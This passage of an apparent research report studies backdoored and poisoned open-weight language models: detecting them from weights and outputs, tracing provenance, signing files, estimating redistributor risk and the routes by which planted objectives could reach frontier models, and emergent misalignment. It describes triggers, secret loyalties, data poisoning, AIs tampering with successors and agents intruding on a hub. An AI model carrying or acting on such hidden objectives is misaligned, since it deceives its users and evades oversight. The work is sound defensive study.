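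*Z-PEFT* (2026) describes a weight-only check for altered models that examines smaller units within the attention mechanism and is meant to generalise to new attacks. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment.

### Asking a language model to read the changes

A classifier gives a score but does not explain what a model has learned. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), published in November, tested whether a language model could do better. The hypothetical defender is a company that trusts a base model, receives a fine-tuned version from a supplier and has a short brief saying what the fine-tuning should change.

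Bulut fine-tuned a Gemma model with 270 million weights. The main backdoor made the model write code that sent web requests to an address ending in "invalid" instead of "test". A script compared the model's weights with those of the base model and produced a one-page list of the words that the fine-tuning affected most. In one example, the page showed that the fine-tuning pushed the model towards "invalid" where it was about to write "test", and that none of 22 clean fine-tunes did this.

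A language model then read the page and the brief. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored fine-tunes and correctly described the planted change each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). When the brief said that the new address was intentional, the model flagged only one of the 47, so it was comparing the change with the request, not just reacting to an odd word.

Bulut also tried a cheaper kind of evidence, which came from running both models on six example tasks and listing the words that had become more likely. The language model found more backdoors this way:

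| What the language model read | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the weight changes | 40 of 47 | 0 of 48 |
| Comparison of the two models' outputs | 46 of 47 | 41 of 48 |

The defender did not know the trigger, so the output comparison probably worked because training had made the wrong ending slightly more likely even without the trigger. The difference on full fine-tunes could be due to chance, but the difference on adapters is too large for that.

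Other backdoors were harder to find in the weights. The language model caught 6 of 15 that added an extra web request, and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. It was not clearly better than a short script that applied fixed rules to the same page. The experiment therefore gives little reason to replace ordinary tests with a language model that reads weights, although it does show the value of having a trusted base to compare with. In Bulut's earlier work, a language model picked out the backdoored fine-tune in all 17 pairs, but flagged only 2 of 17 when it judged each model alone.

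A company can write an honest brief for its own supplier. On a hub, the only description usually comes from the uploader.

### A thousand false alarms

Even a good test would raise mostly false alarms if a hub applied it to every upload. Suppose that one model in 100,000 has a planted behaviour, and that a test catches 95% of planted models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it would find the planted one 95% of the time and also flag about 1,000 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model really is planted would be

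$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.00001}{0.95 \times 0.00001 + 0.01 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.00095,$$

or roughly one in 1,050. On a hub with 3.2 million models, the test would find about 30 of 32 planted models and wrongly accuse 32,000 others. Someone would have to investigate all of them, and an investigation may take days and settle nothing.

The rate of one in 100,000 is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one. But it shows why the evaluations so far are too small to justify scanning a whole hub. At that rate, a test would produce about as many true finds as false alarms only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one clean model in 100,000. Showing such a low error rate with reasonable confidence would take about 300,000 clean models without a false alarm. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 150 clean adapters, and Bulut tested 320 clean fine-tunes.

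A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. If it had the same error rates, the two together would still catch 90% of planted models, with about eleven false alarms for each one caught. In practice, both tests might wrongly flag an unusual but harmless fine-tune.

Choosing what to scan may help more. Scanning only the roughly 44,000 repositories that receive nearly all of Hugging Face's downloads would produce about 440 false alarms at a false-positive rate of 1%, which a dedicated team could check. The test is also much more informative for a company that already has grounds for suspicion. If one in a hundred of the models it was considering had a planted behaviour, about half of the flagged models would actually have one.

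### Which model did it come from?

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that checks an uploader's claim about a model's origin against the model's weights. The tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might be 15 gigabytes, then compares this sample with stored samples from 37 base models.

The tool reads the same positions in every model of the same shape, so each sampled weight has a counterpart. If $x$ and $y$ are the two lists of sampled weights, their similarity is

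$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}.$$

Two models trained separately start from different random numbers, so the similarity between their weights is close to zero. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only slightly, so a derivative's similarity to its base is close to one. A 4-bit copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines this score with three other comparisons, such as how widely the weights vary in each layer, and gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

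Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 real models whose developers had documented where they came from. They excluded two from the scoring because they expected the tool to abstain on them. It picked the right parent for all of the other 13 and reported no false matches in 107 comparisons between models from different families. Of the two excluded models, one had extra layers, and the tool found no match. The other was a quantized copy in a format the tool could not fully read, though the tool still ranked the true parent first.

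The tool can also estimate how much each parent model contributed to a merge if the user supplies a list of possible parents. For one merge with published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, it estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. A sample of the weights is enough for this because the same weighted average applies to every weight in the merge.

Comparing weights cannot trace distillation, because the student model takes none of its weights from the teacher. Bin Adil and Aamir also warn that deliberately disguising the weights may defeat the comparison.

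Similarity alone does not show which of two related models came first. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Witness Overlap* that a third model from the same family can settle this. Suppose a model has only two weights. The parent is at $(0,0)$, and two people fine-tune it separately, moving it to $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The directions from the parent to its two children are at right angles, so their cosine is zero. The directions from the first child to the parent and to the other child are more alike, with a cosine of about 0.71. Of the two models being compared, the one with the lower cosine is therefore probably the parent.

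This rule picked the right parent in 95.3% of decisions on 176 models from 16 families. Li and colleagues checked its choices against the parents that uploaders had declared on Hugging Face, so some apparent errors could be mistakes in those declarations.

### What a known base makes possible

A derivative with a confirmed parent can still contain a backdoor. modelDNA misclassified one fine-tune of Llama 2 as a quantized copy because its similarity to the base was 0.9998. A small planted change, such as the DeepSeek Flash edit of 6,144 weights, could leave the similarity score just as high.

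Knowing the base does narrow the search. As with PoisonGPT, a user can subtract the official weights from the copy. How much this reveals depends on what the uploader claims to have done:

- **Exact copy:** every difference should be zero.
- **Quantized copy:** the user can repeat the conversion with the same software and settings. If the two files have the same weights, the redistributor added nothing to them.
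- **Abliterated copy:** in the simplest version of this edit, each altered matrix should differ from the original by $-rr^{\top}W$, with the same direction $r$ throughout. Any further difference that is too large to be rounding needs another explanation.
- **Fine-tune or merge:** most weights may differ for legitimate reasons, so subtraction only gives tests like Bulut's something to work on.

Few users will repeat a conversion to check a model they only want to try briefly, but a hub or a large company could do it for popular copies. The comparison also cannot reveal a backdoor in the developer's own release.

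### Who published the file?

Changing even one weight changes a file's digest, or fingerprint, so a user who knows the original's digest can tell whether a download is identical to it. Digests also help investigators trace copies, as when Cornelißen matched a file in Ollama's library to one of timdedid's models. Digests would also have exposed Mir2k's template change, because a file saved on the first day no longer matched the one on the hub after November 26.

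A digest is useful only if it comes from a trustworthy source, which users can check with a signature. The publisher signs the digest with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. If an attacker re-registers a deleted account and uploads a new file under the old name, the file will lack a valid signature from the original owner, and programs that require this signature will reject it.

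A signature shows who approved a file but doesn't show how the model behaves. Mithril could have validly signed PoisonGPT with a key belonging to its fake "EleuterAI" account. Someone who steals a developer's key can sign an altered model in the developer's name. The developer's signature also doesn't cover a copy that someone else has quantized, because the new file has a different digest. The person who made the copy can sign it, but users have to decide whether to trust that person.

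A certificate can also link a model to the code and data used to train it. Mithril designed AICert, the product it promoted with PoisonGPT, to do this. A security chip in the training machine helps to prove which code and data were used and which weights they produced. A buyer could then check a developer's account of how it made a model. The certificate would still be valid if the data contained poisoned examples, but an investigator who could obtain the data would know exactly what to search.

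Mithril released AICert as open-source software, but model publishers do not routinely issue such certificates. Signing has made more progress. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a common tool for signing models in 2025, and Nvidia signs the models in its own catalogue. AISLE advises companies to prefer signed weights with a recorded history. Hugging Face does not require uploaders to sign their changes, so a missing signature alone is no reason to suspect a model.

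## How does the number of redistributors change the likelihood of planted objectives?

As more people alter and republish models, it becomes more likely that at least one of those people has planted an objective. The chance that a given user runs such a model rises far less, because most uploads have very few users. The number of redistributors matters least for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, because their developers usually train their own weights.

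Nobody knows how often redistributors plant hidden objectives, so any calculation of the risk has to assume a rate. The calculation can still show what the risk depends on.

### Does a planted model exist somewhere?

Researchers have published models with planted objectives and disclosed what they had done. One is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B with the hidden aim that Anthropic gave its own model, and some of the AuditBench test models have secret loyalties. It is not known whether anyone has published such a model without disclosing the objective.

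Suppose there are $N$ redistributors and each has the same small probability $p$ of secretly planting an objective. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refrain is $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that at least one planted model exists is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With an invented $p$ of 1 in 100,000, the result depends heavily on $N$:

| Redistributors | Chance that at least one planted model exists | Expected number of planters |
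|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 426,000 | 99% | 4.3 |

The last row uses the upper limit on the number of Hugging Face accounts that have a model with 200 or more downloads. With that many accounts, the probability can hardly rise any further, so the expected number is more informative.

Real redistributors do not all have the same $p$. Most would never plant anything, and a few might be keen to. This variation alone makes little difference to the result. If 100 of the 100,000 redistributors each had a 1 in 100 chance of planting something and the rest had no chance, the average $p$ would be the same, and the chance that at least one plants something would still be 63%.

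The likelihood of planted objectives depends more on who redistributes models than on how many redistributors there are. Another 100,000 hobbyists who only want to quantize models for their friends might add almost nothing to the risk, while one determined intelligence agency could add more than all of them.

Redistributors do not act independently either. For the same average $p$, a shared cause makes it less likely that any planted models exist, but more likely that there are many if there is one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody releases an easy tool for planting objectives, and that each redistributor's $p$ is 1 in 10,000 if they do and zero otherwise. The average is still 1 in 100,000, but with 100,000 redistributors the chance that a planted model exists falls from 63% to 10%. If the tool does appear, about ten redistributors would be expected to use it.

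One criminal apparently ran all seven Hugging Face accounts behind the fake Qwen2 models, so counting accounts would have overstated the number of independent decisions. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July could have affected thousands of models if they had tried to and had got a little further.

### Does a given user run one?

A planted model that nobody downloads harms nobody. To estimate exposure, the chance that a randomly chosen use of a model involves a working planted objective, one has to add up the risk from every model:

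$$\text{exposure} = \sum_i s_i\,q_i\,r_i\,u_i.$$

For each model $i$, $s_i$ is its share of all use, $q_i$ is the chance that someone planted an objective in it or in a model it descends from, $r_i$ is the chance that the objective survived any later changes, and $u_i$ is the chance that nobody detected the objective before the user ran the model.

In the simplest case, every model has a $q$ of 1 in 100,000, and planted objectives always survive and escape detection. The shares add up to one, so exposure is 1 in 100,000 however many models there are. Going from 1,000 redistributors to 100,000 raises the chance that a planted model exists from 1% to 63%, but does not change the average user's risk.

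More redistributors can therefore raise exposure only if they take users away from safer models or make existing models less safe. Most have too few users to do the former. On Hugging Face, 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of downloads, so the average repository in that group has

$$\frac{99.2/1.5}{0.8/98.5} \approx 8{,}100$$

times as many downloads as the average repository outside it.

Suppose 100,000 newcomers each publish one model, and each model is as popular as the average repository in the obscure 98.5%. Together they would get about 0.03% of downloads. Suppose also that each newcomer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of planting something, ten times the chance for an established publisher. At least one newcomer would almost certainly plant something, but the average risk per download would rise by only about 0.25%, from 1 in 100,000 to 1.0025 in 100,000.

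This average does not apply to someone who tries new uncensored models from unknown accounts. That person faces the newcomers' rate of 1 in 10,000 per model, so trying fifty in a year carries about a 0.5% chance of running one with a planted objective.

Downloads are even more concentrated at the very top, where about 200 models account for nearly half of the total, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. However, downloads are only a rough guide to use.

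The hub-wide figures may exaggerate the concentration for planted objectives. Many of the most downloaded models are small search tools, which have no opportunity to pursue an objective. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* notes that models with more than 70 billion weights made up only 3% of the download volume measured in 2026. Redistributors' copies probably have a larger share among models that can hold a conversation or control tools, because so many people need a quantized version, but no public figures show how large that share is.

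### When the altered model has descendants

One altered model can reach far more people if others build on it. Take an invented base model that accounts for 2% of all use on a hub. Quantized copies of it account for another 3% and fine-tunes for 1%. Somebody plants an objective in the base before anyone makes the copies:

| Version | Share of use | Chance that the objective survives | Share of use affected |
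|---|---|---|---|
| The base itself | 2% | 100% | 2.00% |
| Quantized copies | 3% | 95% | 2.85% |
| Fine-tunes | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| Total | 6% | | 5.05% |

The planted objective would affect about 5% of all use. It would take 18 million average obscure repositories to affect as much, but Hugging Face has only about 3 million model repositories in total.

A major quantizer such as Unsloth is in a similar position. An account with 1% of a hub's downloads has more reach than all the obscure repositories combined, which share 0.8%. An attacker who stole the password to such an account would increase ordinary users' exposure more than a hundred thousand new uploaders could.

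Redistributors have also come to depend on fewer base models as their numbers have grown. Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and adaptations rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, according to ATOM Report figures in Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Sequoia, a venture capital firm that wants American companies to have a domestic alternative, says it is not alleging that Qwen or any other Chinese model contains a backdoor. It argues that having a model's weights is not enough to prove it has no backdoor, and that this risk may be acceptable in consumer products but not in defence or critical infrastructure.

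A popular base has a large $s$, but its $q$ and $u$ are probably smaller than those of an obscure upload because its developer has a business to lose and thousands of people test the model. Banerjee points out a similar trade-off in the choice of trigger. A backdoor that activated in every American codebase would do great damage, but somebody would probably discover it before release. One that needed an obscure phrase would be easier to hide but would affect only code containing that phrase.

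Agents that talk to one another might weaken this trade-off. Banerjee imagines millions of agents built on the same backdoored base model, where one triggered agent sends the trigger phrase to others in ordinary messages and they pass it on. He calls this a quick idea that he hasn't fully tested. If it worked, a narrow trigger would no longer keep the damage small, and the risks to users of the same base model would not be independent.

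### Who would want to?

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider states the most likely to plant hidden behaviour in a frontier model, because states have the money, the skill and a record of sabotaging important technology. They rate terrorist organisations and insiders at AI companies as moderately likely. They also expect that AI systems with their own aims may one day tamper with their successors.

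They leave ordinary criminals off the list because ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort. They do consider one money-making scheme, in which an attacker makes a model rate certain shares too favourably, buys those shares and waits for investors to follow the model's advice. But the attacker could not predict how much the advice would move the market, would have to time the purchases correctly and might attract regulators' attention.

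Their argument about skill is less convincing for open-weight models on a hub, where ProjectDiscovery planted a working backdoor for under $50. Their argument about money still holds, because a model that favours one supplier profits only someone connected with that supplier, and only if the model's users make purchases and follow its advice.

People who want influence have better reasons to plant an objective than people who want quick money. A company might want coding models to recommend its services, or a government might want a popular translation model to soften criticism of the government. A hub suits them because they can publish under any name without breaking into anything. If someone noticed the bias, the publisher could blame lopsided training data, which would be hard to disprove without a record of how the model was trained.

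The main obstacle for an attacker is reaching enough users. Most repositories get fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, so a government that could hack its targets directly would gain little from planting hidden behaviour in one of them. But an attacker with a particular victim in mind needs only that victim to download the model. A model for an uncommon language or a specialised type of industrial equipment might have forty users, and one of them could be the ministry or factory the attacker cares about.

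Such an attacker would still have to make the objective work. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour a particular person or organisation under private conditions. They checked 20 outputs from each model by hand and found the intended behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% respectively. But even before this training, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts 70% of the time. With results like these, an attacker could not be sure the training had planted anything.

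Banerjee and Aarne wrote in June 2026 that current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, but might acquire them soon. Banerjee considers secret loyalties the most severe long-term threat if training can reliably give a model a particular disposition and others would struggle to prove the model has it. He finds both assumptions plausible but is fairly uncertain about them.

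### Can the malware scans supply a rate?

One could replace the invented $p$ with a measured rate. Düzgün found five malicious models in 3,273,389 repositories, or about one in 655,000. Among the repositories with GGUF files, the only format in which the scan found any, the rate was about one in 45,000.

Neither figure can be used to estimate the likelihood of planted objectives, because the scan did not cover what the weights had learned. The five models also came from two accounts, so they represent at most two decisions to attack.

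The true rate for altered weights could be lower than Düzgün's rate for malware, since attackers profit sooner from malware. It could also be higher, because models with undetected planted objectives could stay online for years and accumulate. Hugging Face disabled all five of Düzgün's models within days, so a count of such models on any one date includes only recent attacks.

Public registries of software packages, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, have let anyone upload for longer than model hubs have. Criminals regularly publish malicious packages there, often under names that resemble popular ones. Trusted contributors can also plant malicious code. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. The person who planted it had contributed useful work for about two years and had become one of the tool's maintainers.

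That history makes it reasonable to expect some attackers among a large number of model publishers. theCUBE Research argues that hubs will increasingly need the protections that software suppliers use, including signed files, reproducible builds and behavioural tests. It also warns that AI agents that download models on their own could spread a malicious model faster than human developers would.

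The record of attacks on software registries is a better guide to malware in model repositories than to planted objectives. A malicious package can steal passwords as soon as a developer installs it, so criminals have a much stronger motive to publish one than to plant an objective in a model's weights. Investigators can also read a package's code and confirm what it does, which is why counts of registry attacks exist.

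Attacks also spread differently through models than through software packages. Many programs fetch new versions of the packages they depend on, so one bad release can reach them within hours, and a corrected release can repair them almost as fast. A derivative contains its own copy of the base model's weights, so someone who took over the base model's account could not alter existing derivatives, and a developer who discovered a planted objective could not repair them by publishing a clean version. Fine-tuning may also weaken the objective, whereas a program that includes a malicious package normally runs the attacker's code unchanged.

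### How could one get into a frontier model?

The developer of a frontier model does not pick uploads from a hub at random. Suppose it uses twenty outside models during training, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying a planted objective, and an objective has a one in ten chance of passing into the new model without anyone noticing. The risk is then about

$$20 \times 0.00001 \times 0.1 = 0.00002,$$

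or 1 in 50,000. Adding 99,000 redistributors to the hub would not change this unless the developer began to use more outside models, or less trustworthy ones.

The most direct route is to start from someone else's weights, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Composer 2 has many professional users, though it may not count as a frontier model. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor trained the model further on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2 as a real example of the practice they studied.

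Their backdoors survived much less later training than a product like Composer 2 goes through, so their percentages are weak evidence about such a product. A company as large as Composer 2's maker can also get the weights directly from the original developer. The risk then depends on whether that developer, here Moonshot AI, planted anything, and not on how many other people republish Kimi.

A developer that trains its own weights may still use outside models as tools, for instance to filter training data or grade answers. Thinking Machines, an American company, used two automated graders to train its Inkling model. One scored answers against a checklist, and the other searched the web to check their claims. If a developer used a tampered open-weight model for such a job, the model's slight bias toward one supplier could affect the scores of many answers. Inkling's reinforcement learning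 involved more than 30 million attempts at tasks. There is no sign that anyone tampered with its graders.

Ordinary malware might be a shorter route. Banerjee and Aarne worry about attackers who get inside a developer's systems and replace the real weights with a version they trained themselves. In their report's opening scenario, the attackers get in by sending deceptive emails to employees. An employee who ran an infected upload on a work computer could give them a similar opening, even if the upload contained no planted objective or no weights at all. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers sign each saved version of their weights and check it again at every later stage.

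Planted objectives can also enter a model through training data that other models generated. Thinking Machines trained Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on examples generated by open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5. According to the company, this fine-tuning was the first step after pretraining and used a small fraction of the computing, most of which went into the reinforcement learning that followed. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) places it less precisely, in the final phase of training.

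A hidden trait would not easily pass from Kimi to Inkling through unrelated text, because subliminal learning seems to require that both models share a base. Banerjee concludes that an attacker would have to get a frontier developer to train on data from a compromised version of its own model. Outsiders can make such a version of Inkling because its weights are public, but they would have to steal the weights of a closed model first.

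Visible bias can pass between unrelated models more easily because the text contains it, but it does not always do so. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps in China. A model that another developer had made from it said there was evidence that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Thinking Machines trained Inkling to answer questions on censored topics directly, and it did so in an outside test. That is reassuring about a bias the developer knew to look for, but nobody could have written a similar test for an objective they had never heard of.

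Someone who wants to influence a frontier model from outside would probably do better to publish text than models, because developers collect huge amounts of public text. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They also report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted a backdoor in DeepSeek R1 by putting text in public code repositories.

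Banerjee describes a similar case that seems to have been an accident. Pliny had posted so many jailbreak prompts on X that Grok 4, which was trained on posts from the site, dropped its safeguards when a user typed "!Pliny".

Biased text can also enter a model without anyone intending it. Fortune (2026) reported on research into Chinese state-controlled media in a public training dataset. The findings suggest that China's information controls may affect models built elsewhere, but they do not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

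Publishing text is a crude method, because the attacker cannot tell whether it will get past the developer's filters or have the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne doubt it could plant a sophisticated loyalty, which may need more precise training. Access to the private data used later in training would give an attacker more control, but getting it usually requires an insider. The people best placed to plant an objective in a frontier model are therefore the developer's own staff and executives, and whoever can recruit or hack them, and this group does not grow with the number of accounts on Hugging Face.

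### Harmful changes that nobody planted

As more people fine-tune models, there are also more accidents. In 2025 researchers discovered that training a model on a narrow kind of bad example could make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes a model that had learned to write insecure code. When asked for three philosophical thoughts, it replied that AIs were superior to humans and should enslave them.

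The apparent purpose of the examples affects how much broad misbehaviour results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that most of it disappeared when the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

That paper traces the effect to a kind of character that the base model already represents with a small set of directions in its internal signals. Fine-tuning on bad examples from each of four unrelated subjects relied on these directions. It normally led to misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, but blocking the directions during training reduced this to zero. Adding the same signal to a model that had not been trained on bad examples produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

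The weakness therefore seems to come with the base model. Consistent with this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal signals as it read test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and could predict from them how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. Two strangers who fine-tune the same base on different subjects might get similar misbehaviour, and a tester who noticed the resemblance could easily suspect that someone had planted it in the base.

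In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open-weight models with 8 billion to 671 billion weights and found emergent misalignment consistently in only two. Larger models were more susceptible. In a further test with medical data, stopping training early prevented models from becoming untruthful on other subjects in 67% of cases. A professional team would probably watch for overtraining, but a hobbyist who leaves an adapter training overnight might not.

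Fine-tunes that misbehave by accident could easily outnumber those with planted objectives. Suppose people publish 100,000 fine-tunes and one in a thousand is trained on sufficiently bad examples. If one in six of those develops broad misbehaviour, roughly the share Schreiber and Goldstein found, there would be about 17 accidental cases, compared with one deliberate case at the invented rate of 1 in 100,000. Both numbers grow in proportion to the number of fine-tunes.

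The two kinds of case differ in how hard they are to detect. If a model's replies openly claim that AIs should rule the world, a publisher who chatted with it for ten minutes would probably notice. These experiments also show only that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour, far beyond the training examples. They don't show that it produces an emergent objective that the model then conceals.

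In subtler cases, it can be hard to tell a planted behaviour from an accidental one. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports tests in which the company asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs and mentioned subjects that are sensitive in China. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% of the programs had severe security flaws, nearly one and a half times the rate without such a mention.

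DeepSeek-R1 reportedly writes more vulnerable code when prompts contain political triggers. This looks just like a backdoor, but CrowdStrike suggested that it could be emergent misalignment. The effect may not be real. gersonkroiz's *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes a failed attempt to reproduce it, though perhaps it failed because of the method. If the effect is real, models built on DeepSeek-R1 could inherit it whether or not anyone intended it.
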